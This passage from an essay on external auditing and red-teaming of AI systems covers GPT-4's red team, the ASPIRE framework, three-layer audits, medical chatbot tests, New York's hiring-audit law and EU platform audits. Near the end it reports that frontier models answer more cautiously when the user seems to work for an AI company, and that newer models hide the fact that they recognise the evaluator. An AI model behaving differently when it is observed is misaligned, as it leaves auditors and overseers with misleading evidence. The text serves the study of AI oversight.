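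Accounts differ on the testers' hours, pay and number. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* and reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model. If that range held for 50 people, they worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, at most about what one person works in a year. Most of those interviewed received about $100 an hour. Labenz, by contrast, says he worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay. He also counted only about 30 participants, half of them engaged, while the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits 41 testers by name.

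The ASPIRE paper reports that GPT-4 underwent six months of evaluations before release. According to OpenAI, that period covered safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes to the model, and outside testing was only part of it. The recommended minimum of six months' external scrutiny is therefore considerably more than GPT-4 received, so GPT-4 gets a low mark for Resources.

Expertise was the strongest point. The testers' fields included nuclear risk, chemistry, law, education and healthcare, and their work led to changes. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, used GPT-4 to propose a new nerve agent and, with added tools, to find somewhere to make it. OpenAI then worked to prevent such results in the released version. But the system card acknowledges that the testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that their selection probably influenced which risks they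 noticed. Murgia found only one African tester, a lawyer from Nairobi. The human-rights researcher Roya Pakzad tested the model in both English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi, a problem OpenAI would have been less likely to hear about with fewer testers like her.

The exercise was useful to OpenAI. Security testers told Murgia that the model's answers became considerably safer over the period, and many of the red team thought the assessment rigorous. One member, Aviv Ovadya, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that such testing had to go further. The exercise was much less useful as a source of public information, because people outside OpenAI learned the results mainly from a report that OpenAI wrote.

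### No weights and no pass marks

Another reader could grade GPT-4 differently without misreading ASPIRE, because the framework does not specify how much fine-tuning is enough, whether excellent experts can make up for poor access, or which failure should invalidate the whole audit. A company could therefore advertise that it satisfies five of the six criteria even if the missing one is Independence.

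The criteria should not count equally, because some affect what scrutinisers find and others affect whether anyone hears about it. A skilled team with good access and enough time can still tell the public nothing if the developer controls publication. Control over post-scrutiny actions therefore looks like a minimum condition for public accountability, though not for improving a product. In discussing the limits of their paper, Anderljung and colleagues similarly say that scrutiny matters only if it changes important decisions, which may require regulators and the public to have more power over developers. They also expect scrutiny to miss some important risks, warn that people may trust it too much, and say that developers remain responsible for safety.

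The ASPIRE paper deliberately leaves out the details, on the grounds that concrete rules depend on the situation and the political context. It gives only advice that seemed sound in most circumstances. That is reasonable for a workshop paper, but a regulator would still have to work out most of the details.

Later work has supplied some of the missing grades, usually for narrower questions. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) grades a company's written safety policy partly on external scrutiny, meaning whether independent experts review the policy and whether third parties audit how the company carries it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the replication of tests by third parties a weight of 15% within one part of its rating. It scored OpenAI's framework at 25% on that item because OpenAI promised only to work with third parties when it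 judged that necessary. Such scores make companies easier to compare, but they measure what a company has promised, while an ASPIRE-style review would also cover what the testers actually received.

Brundage, Anderljung and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. The proposal places the best practice at the time at the first level, recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and considers the upper two not yet feasible. The levels fill part of the gap that ASPIRE left, because they show readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The auditors in this proposal also do both jobs that the scientist comparison separates, because they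 can change methods and scope when they find something unexpected.

Other papers cite the ASPIRE paper for its general points. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists it among the works arguing that evidence about a model is credible only if outsiders can examine it independently of its developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites it on the danger that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can do rigorous evaluations. This danger points to a tension within the framework, because strict vetting protects the model but will tend to favour established groups in rich countries, while the Expertise criterion calls for a diversity of institutions, cultures and languages.

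Some of the recommendations now have counterparts in official rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. But the earlier vagueness remains in the Code, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). That paper proposes access levels to make the term more precise.

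### Paying scrutinisers without controlling them

Under ASPIRE, developers should fund their scrutinisers but also give up some control over the scrutinisers' pay. They can do both if someone else chooses the scrutinisers and sets their pay, as a central fund would. But Anderljung and colleagues propose neither a central fund nor any other mechanism. Without one, the Resources criterion can undermine Independence, because the easiest way for a developer to provide "enough" money is to hire the scrutinisers itself.

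Computing power is a harder problem than money. A foundation or a government can pay a tester's salary, but the developer of a closed model normally controls the interface the tester needs to use it. The paper suggests that developers supply free credits for this use, but a tester whose credits run out loses access regardless of the contract's terms.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows one way of handling the tension. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and tokens, the units in which they measure model use. This removes the pressure that fees can create, but developers can still exert pressure through access. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three concerned models from DeepSeek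 and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download.

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This guards against buying a favorable verdict in a single case, but an assessor who hopes for another contract may still want to please the company. Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which it says is to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts it released, results from an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor needs written permission to disclose them. Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from the public version without that approval. OpenAI therefore has the most control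 over publication before a model's release, when a bad result could still change the decision to release it.

OpenAI has allowed critical assessments to be published under such terms, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review. But outsiders cannot tell whether it has stopped others.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. These evaluators should see much more than ARC could in 2023. But the same paper finds that outside evaluations still typically depend on a company agreeing to them or paying for them, and that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. Under the ASPIRE criteria, this is a large gain in Access but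 little change so far in Independence.

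## The case for auditing in three layers

Even a fully independent auditor with good access and plenty of money would have to decide what to examine, when, and by which criteria. Mökander and colleagues address these questions for large language models. They reviewed 126 documents on AI auditing, held more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers, and looked for the smallest set of audits that could find the risks. They settled on three: audits of the company that builds the model, of the model itself, and of the products that people build on it.

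### Why the older methods fail

Auditors of a single-purpose system can start from its purpose. If software looks for fractures in X-rays, they can ask whether that is a legitimate use, compare its answers with those of radiologists, and find out what happened to the patients. A newly trained language model has no single purpose to start from, and auditors can't observe its effects because nobody has used it yet.

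Testing a model once is not enough, because large models can show abilities that their developers did not predict, and some keep learning from new data. Mökander and colleagues therefore insist on monitoring after release.

Mökander and colleagues reject auditing only the finished products because a company that builds a product on a foundation model has no control over how the developer gathered the model's training data. They think the developer should take precautions against foreseeable harm at the stages it controls. But auditing only the developer would miss harms that depend on context, since what counts as toxic speech or unjust discrimination varies between countries and settings.

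### What happens at each layer

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The developer as an organisation | The trained model and its training data | A product built on the model |
| Timing | Before anyone adapts the model to a product | After initial training, before release | Before launch and continuously afterwards |
| Access | Staff, premises, internal records, training data | The model's parameters, training methods and data | Usually an ordinary API |
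| Who gets the results | Directors and managers, with extracts for regulators and product builders | The developer and product builders | The public, at least in summary |
| Who should undergo it | Every developer | Every developer | Selected products |

Governance auditors have three tasks. They review how the developer manages quality and risk, since its own specialists may overlook flaws they do not expect. They put together an audit trail, a dated record of the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests. They also map who is responsible for what, so that somebody answers for a failure. Mökander and colleagues use the Gender Shades study to show why the organisation matters. The study found that commercial software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved their products afterwards.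 They could have done so earlier, which suggests that they had managed the risk badly.

Model auditors must judge a model without a use in view. They can inspect the training data for gaps, although this is expensive with a very large dataset, or test the model on many possible uses and combine the results. Mökander and colleagues recommend testing only qualities that bear on a real social or ethical risk, carry over predictably to products, and can be measured with existing tools. They give four examples:

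- Performance is how well the model does on a wide range of tasks.
- Robustness is how well it copes with unexpected or hostile prompts.
- Information security is how hard it is to extract the training data, which may include names and social security numbers.
- Truthfulness covers how often the model states falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are. One test the paper suggests, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 fields.

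Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, later applied the scheme to systems that also produce images, audio or code, and kept only the first three examples.

Application auditors do two kinds of work. In a functionality audit, they check whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether the model's developer intended it for such uses. In an impact audit, they ignore the purpose and study how the product affects its users, other people and the environment. Before launch, they can test the product in a "sandbox", an imitation of the real setting. After launch, they or an automated program can monitor its outputs and raise an alarm if these cross a set limit.

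The auditors at each layer need results from the others. Governance auditors make the developer state which uses it intends and which it forbids, while model auditors document the model's weaknesses. An application auditor needs both documents to judge whether a product is a permitted use and whether its builders have allowed for the weaknesses. Logs of the product's outputs then go to the developer, which should use them to revise the model and its documentation. Governance auditors check that the developer has a procedure for doing so.

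### A medical advice service

Suppose a start-up uses another company's general language model to build a chatbot that tells people how urgently they need a doctor.

Governance auditors visit the developer first. They find that its licence allows health information but forbids diagnosis, that it did not screen its training data for patient records, and that nobody there is responsible for complaints about medical harm. The directors receive the full report, and the start-up receives an extract listing the permitted uses.

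Model auditors find that the model does well on medical exam questions but that its advice changes when a patient describes the same symptoms in different words. They also extract fragments of real patient records from the model. The developer retrains the model to stop the leak and lists the sensitivity to wording as a known weakness.

Application auditors first ask whether the law treats the chatbot as a medical device. They find that it names likely diseases, which the licence forbids, so the start-up must change the product or negotiate a different licence. They also ask what the start-up has done about the sensitivity to wording, such as making the chatbot ask every patient the same follow-up questions. Then they watch members of the public use the service.

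Six months after launch, the logs show that the chatbot often tells people with worsening asthma to wait. The start-up corrects its product and sends the logs to the developer. At the next governance audit, the auditors ask what the developer did with them.

All this might not require a new body. Mökander and colleagues suggest adding application audits of medical products to the testing and certification that medical devices already undergo.

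### What tests of real medical chatbots found

Hannah Rose Kirk, one of the four people who devised the three layers, also worked on a large experiment that is relevant to the medical case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. The participants had to name the relevant medical conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models from 2024, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

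When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group, and were no better than that group at choosing the level of care. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models often mentioned a relevant condition that the user then didn't include in the answer. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

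Tests of the models alone did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Tests with simulated patients in place of the human participants didn't predict the failures either. These results strongly support a separate application audit with real users. They are less encouraging for model audits. Mökander and colleagues require anything a model auditor tests to carry over predictably from the model to its use, and medical knowledge did not. Newer models would probably score higher on exam questions, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether their users would do better too.

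A second study examined a product already open to the public, much as an application auditor would. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave them 960 answers. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed to go to hospital at once.

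The 64 answers covered only two emergencies, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as strokes, the service never made this mistake. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), put the same 60 cases to six leading models in four formats and found no stable error rate across the formats. The results depended heavily on the form of the answer and on how the researchers converted free text to a four-point scale. An auditor could therefore report a quite different figure after changing the format, though the reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

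Mökander and colleagues had warned of this problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They expected it mainly in model audits, when testing for qualities such as truthfulness and robustness, but the dispute over ChatGPT Health shows that application audits have it too.

ChatGPT Health also differs from the imagined start-up because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. The company could pass warnings about the model's weaknesses to its own product team without any outsider seeing them. The service also raises privacy questions because users can share their medical records with it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). Mökander and colleagues would leave part of that risk to application auditors, because testing the model alone cannot reveal everything a product might infer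 about its users.

### Who would carry out the audits

Mökander and colleagues want outside auditors at all three layers but do not say who they should be. They describe five possibilities: private firms, as in accounting; a government agency, like the FDA; an industry body; a non-profit, like the Rainforest Alliance in forestry; or an international organisation, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Private firms have a reason to innovate but also to please their clients, while a government agency would be more uniform and independent but perhaps slower. Different auditors could audit different layers, since few organisations understand corporate governance, machine learning and, say, medicine equally well.

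Raji and colleagues began with the institution around the audit, and Anderljung and colleagues with what outsiders need to do good work. Mökander and colleagues designed the audit itself but left the choice of auditor and the follow-up to others. A developer could therefore follow every step with an auditor it had picked and paid. Mökander and colleagues argue that publishing the results of governance audits stops companies from hiding bad outcomes, but they expect the full reports normally to stay private, so the public might never see them.

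They also want auditors and developers to collaborate, because developers have the expertise and resources that testing requires. They accept that people may reasonably doubt the independence of such audits. They advise developers to set up and fund an independent industry body, and to let other companies use a model only if those companies agree to application audits.

The three audits cannot solve some problems. An auditor cannot prevent a capable model from putting translators out of work, and someone who wants to misuse a model needs to find only one weakness that everyone else missed. Governance audits are also practical only while few companies can build large models. If open-source or personalised versions multiply, auditors will have many more developers and models to examine. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar add in their 2024 version of the scheme that any fixed procedure risks becoming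 obsolete as systems grow more autonomous.

### An audit that ends in a verdict

The three-layer scheme is vague about what an auditor should conclude. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Khoa Lam and five co-authors, fills this gap by borrowing directly from financial auditing. They call their method a criterion audit: an independent evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. It has five steps:

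1. The auditor learns how the system works and sets the scope.
2. The company submits documents as evidence that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching the company repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with a result for each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed.

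Lam and colleagues mostly prefer to have the company run the tests and the auditor check them, rather than have the auditor test the system directly. This is cheaper when a company has many algorithms. They also think it helps independence, because people are poor judges of their own testing. They acknowledge that it increases the risk of rubber-stamping. The company also keeps more influence over the evidence. Their definition of independence lets the company pay the auditor, provided there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

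Lam and colleagues developed their audit method for New York City's law on hiring software. The law requires only a statistical comparison of how the software treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. They wrote eight criteria for that comparison, then added three on who in the company is responsible for bias and three on the company's assessment of the risks. Findings from each part can affect what auditors check in the others. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor checking the statistics should ask whether the company's measure of bias takes the order of candidates into account.

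For the medical chatbot, an auditor would have to turn an aim such as "safe advice" into verifiable conditions. The auditor might check that the start-up has tested the service on members of the public and that a named person has the authority to withdraw it. This method depends on requirements that somebody else has written, so it works best for application audits, where laws and professional standards already exist, and is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model.

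Even when the law requires an audit, its verdict may have little effect. In New York, an employer could use a hiring tool that had failed its audit, as long as the audit had taken place within the past year and the employer had published a summary of the results. Lam and colleagues also found little to stop auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients, so a firm with stricter rules on independence than the law demanded could lose business. The six researchers all work for BABL AI, which has sold these audits since 2022, so they know the market firsthand but also have a commercial interest in the spread of auditing, which they disclose. They still warn that audits under their framework may be of poor quality until regulators can certify standards and enforce the law.

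## The case that audits reassure without informing

All the proposals so far assume that people learn something from an audit. Critics argue that companies use audits as cover, that auditors have no agreed standards, and that nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to support a verdict. Most of these critics want to improve audits rather than abandon them.

### Audits as cover

Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, use the term "audit-washing", after greenwashing, for when a company gets credit for being accountable without doing the work. They point out that lawmakers can make an audit a condition of immunity from liability. A lenient audit could then protect the company in court as well as in the press. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) likewise warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect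 AI companies more than it protects people.

In one of three early cases that Raji and colleagues describe, the job-interview company HireVue controlled both the scope of ORCAA's audit and its publication. HireVue made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement and released the results through its own public relations channels. An applicant could easily find out that an audit had taken place, but not what the auditor had left out.

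Pymetrics, which sold game-like tests for screening job applicants, had a better audit. Researchers at Northeastern University conducted it using a method they called a "cooperative audit" and published it as an academic paper. But Pymetrics helped frame the questions, and Raji and colleagues think this compromised the auditors' independence. Still, readers can see which questions the auditors asked and notice which are missing.

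Clearview AI sells face-recognition software built on photographs it collected from the web. It advertised the software as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", based on a test it had arranged itself. The test used a method that the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, had used to expose errors in a competitor's product. Even if the score was correct, it did not address the main complaint against Clearview, which was that it had collected people's photographs without their consent. That complaint led to legal action in California, Illinois and the EU.

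Raji and colleagues reply that such failures come from how the audits were designed. If an oversight board had set the scope and a public registry had held the report, HireVue could not have controlled either, and Pymetrics could not have shaped the questions. The reply works less well for Clearview, because no audit system can stop a company from running a well-known test on itself and advertising a good score. A regulator could punish a false claim, but Clearview's may have been true and irrelevant.

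The companies still have much of this control. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. That is a fair description of most testing before release, but "entirely" is too strong, since METR has evaluated Chinese models without a partnership with their developers.

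### What New York's hiring law produced

A law can take some of these choices away from companies. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 and was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It requires employers to have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but some news outlets reported when it took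 effect that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) was the first large check on compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Most of the 391 employers in the sample were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

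The roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because one gives the score less weight. An employer that shows no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may have an audit that it prefers not to show. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them.

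Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, but there are reasons to doubt it. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues say that their data are consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it.

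An employer could have a sound financial reason to hide a bad result. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win much more than that in a lawsuit.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. They also found that missing data could change the results. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.84, above the 0.80 that the four-fifths rule requires. If another 20 rejected applicants never stated their sex and all of them were women, the true ratio is 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the audited tools could violate the rule if the audits counted applicants whose data is missing.

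The New York State Comptroller, the state's official auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection agency had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of which never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

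All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so neither the city's count nor the Comptroller's covers employers who published nothing. The law has the most trouble reaching these employers.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under this law such evidence would be hard to find even if non-compliance were common. The agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to look for violations without a complaint, to research why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told the law firm's clients that the agency had a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and advised them to list their automated hiring tools.

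Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had responded to the law by avoiding the tools altogether, although the city had not yet brought an enforcement action. Applicants gained only if the people who then read their applications were fairer than the tools, and the law does not require anyone to measure that.

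Most of what went wrong in New York suggests that the problem was the law's design rather than auditing itself. The city let employers decide whether they were covered, set no minimum score, didn't collect the reports in one place and waited for complaints before enforcing the law. Lawmakers could reverse each of these choices. The first would be easy to avoid for frontier models, because a law can define the few developers it covers by model size or spending.

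The incentive to hide a bad result is harder to remove. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered employers a safe harbour for audits they published under a local law. A safe harbour would make honest publication less risky, but it would also bring back the liability shield that makes audit-washing worthwhile. A narrower rule might stop courts from penalising a company for publishing a bad result but leave it liable for the discrimination itself. That distinction is hard to draw in practice, because the published ratio is often the best evidence of the discrimination.

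### The yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU made fewer of these mistakes. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires independent audits, at least once a year, of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission names the services covered, so companies don't decide this for themselves. Each company must pay for its audit and publish the report. The auditor judges whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, and gives an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative.

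The companies choose their auditors, but the Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long one auditor may serve the same company. Most of the first reports, published in late 2024, came from large accountancy firms. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's auditor was Holistic AI, which specialises in checking AI systems.

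Several of these audits ended in a negative opinion, which shows that hired auditors do not always reassure. An auditor may well give its own client bad news when the law lists the duties and requires a published conclusion on them.

The audits were less informative on the broadest duties. In 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, Raji and colleagues warned that no auditor could examine an entire large platform alone and that the proposal's definitions gave little guidance on what performance to expect. The final Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to minors, and an auditor must either decide what those words mean or accept the platform's interpretation. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, and these tended to be the duties the public most wanted to know about.

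The European audits were better at establishing whether a platform had a working complaints system than whether its recommendations harmed teenagers. Better rules on independence would not fix this, because auditors would still lack a standard for judging such harm.

### Auditing without agreed standards

ESG reporting shows that assurance can spread before standards do. The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee suggested in 2021 that audits on the ESG model might work even better than regulation. Raji and colleagues counter with a 2012 study of American companies' climate disclosures. Even within one industry, some companies disclosed nothing, some used stock phrases, and others gave detailed figures on emissions and energy, although the securities regulator had issued guidance to all of them. Raji and colleagues also quote a complaint that firms vouching for such reports often use standards too general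 to give readers much practical assurance.

Two companies could both advertise an "audited" chatbot even if one auditor tested for racial bias and the other tested whether the chatbot helps people make weapons. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, found that without common standards such claims are hard to verify and may make harm worse. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous while ignoring the real risks.

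Frontier audits still had no agreed standard in September 2026, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). Demands on auditors were growing anyway. That month, Anthropic head Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators placed inside AI companies verify whether the companies were slowing the development of more capable models.

The usual answer is that standards develop through practice. Raji and colleagues cite some evidence that auditing makes companies' information more consistent, and they suggest starting from questions already found in existing law. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that evaluation methods can advance in parallel with longer-term standards. The Forum is an industry body whose members would be audited, so they have an interest in starting with loose rules. Still, the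 argument is sensible, and accountants also began auditing before their rules were complete.

New York offers some evidence that people can learn from early audits even under a poor law. Lam and colleagues worked out their detailed audit criteria by applying the law, and Gerchick and colleagues drew ten recommendations for future laws from the published audits. But the reports came as documents, slides and web pages, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports and putting them into a common form. Auditors and lawmakers can learn from early audits only if somebody keeps the reports and makes them comparable, and outsiders will learn much less from confidential audits of frontier models.

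A standard for independence can also reassure people even when evaluators who meet it have ties to the company they are evaluating. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company under evaluation, past consulting for it and pending job offers from it. He adds that the standard cannot address evaluators' fear of losing future access. He is a single, hostile critic, but the loopholes he describes are specific enough for the Forum to close or defend.

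### Verdicts that the measurements cannot support

Even an independent auditor with a clear standard depends on measurements. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) describes a mismatch between AI systems' results on fixed benchmarks and their performance in real use. Companies still use benchmarks to decide whether to release a model and to market it, and benchmarks also appear in outside critiques and government procurement guidelines. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) call current evaluation practice "strikingly thin". Ho also co-wrote the 2022 proposal for outside audits, so this doubt is not confined to opponents of auditing.

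Testing before release has improved faster than monitoring afterwards. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a study that drew on experts in government, industry and universities and found that even the vocabulary for monitoring released systems is immature. As a result, there is little evidence on whether a good result before release still holds when the public uses the model. The medical chatbots that did well on exam questions but then failed their users suggest that it may not.

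A model may also behave differently for its examiners. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

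Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past conversations do not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, because samples can show how a model treats ordinary users today but are a poor guide to a rare disaster that has not happened yet.

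Defenders of auditing can answer that an auditor can tell outsiders things they don't know without declaring a model safe. It can check whether the company ran the tests it says it ran, whether it left out bad results, and whether it followed its own release policy. These checks don't require a mature science of AI risk. The auditor can also state its level of confidence and set an expiry date for its conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Ho and colleagues argue for continuing evaluation instead of one-off assessments, and think existing American public law provides much of the authority for it.

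This answer justifies a modest kind of audit, which establishes whether a company has told the truth about its evidence but not whether the evidence is any good. If a model behaves better when it is being tested, an honest auditor chosen by a regulator and paid from a central fund will record the same misleading result as an auditor the company picked. The auditor also can't control how people interpret a careful conclusion. New York's law required only a few ratios, but some press reports said the software would have to be free of bias.

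## What was borrowed from financial and safety auditing

Most of what researchers borrowed for AI audits came from fields where earlier checks had failed. Raji and colleagues drew on American financial auditing for an oversight board, a public record of audits and a ban on auditors selling other services to the clients they audit. They took incident reporting from medicine and aviation, and accreditation from fields where companies choose their own auditors. Anderljung and colleagues took protected testing time from drug and aircraft approval, and the practice of matching scrutiny to risk from aircraft certification and biosafety. Both groups wanted AI auditors to have the privileged access that auditors have in almost every other field.

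In financial and safety auditing, as in AI, the evidence is confidential and the company benefits from favorable findings. These fields also have long records of what happens when checking is weak. According to Brundage and colleagues, American law began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after one medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders campaigned for the federal safety law of 1926, but much stricter standards came only after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956.

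| Feature | Source | Failure or need behind it | AI version | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight board | US financial auditing | Enron's auditor approved false accounts, and the profession policed itself | A body that sets rules for AI auditors, inspects their work and disciplines them | Raji and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues |
| Ban on selling other services | US financial auditing | Enron's auditor checked deals it had helped to design | Auditors may not also sell consulting to the developer | Raji and colleagues |
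| Privileged access | Company accounts, nursing homes, drug trials | The evidence is confidential | Controlled access to models, documents and staff | All three groups |
| Accreditation | Medical devices, toys, organic food, company accounts | Companies choose their auditors, so someone else must vouch for them | A credential that an auditor can lose | Raji and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues |
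| Incident reporting | Drugs, vaccines, aviation | Inspectors can't look everywhere | A national database of harm from algorithms | Raji and colleagues |
| Scrutiny scaled to risk | Aircraft certification, biosafety levels | Expert time is scarce | More testing for more capable or novel models | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Protected testing time | Drug and aircraft approval | The rushed certification of the Boeing 737 MAX | At least six months of outside scrutiny before release | Anderljung and colleagues |
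| Open-ended testing | Car emissions tests, as a warning | Volkswagen's cars behaved well only during tests | Testers who vary their methods and look for surprises | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Public filing | US company filings | Companies can bury bad results | A registry of audit reports, with summaries | Raji and colleagues |

### Enron and the PCAOB

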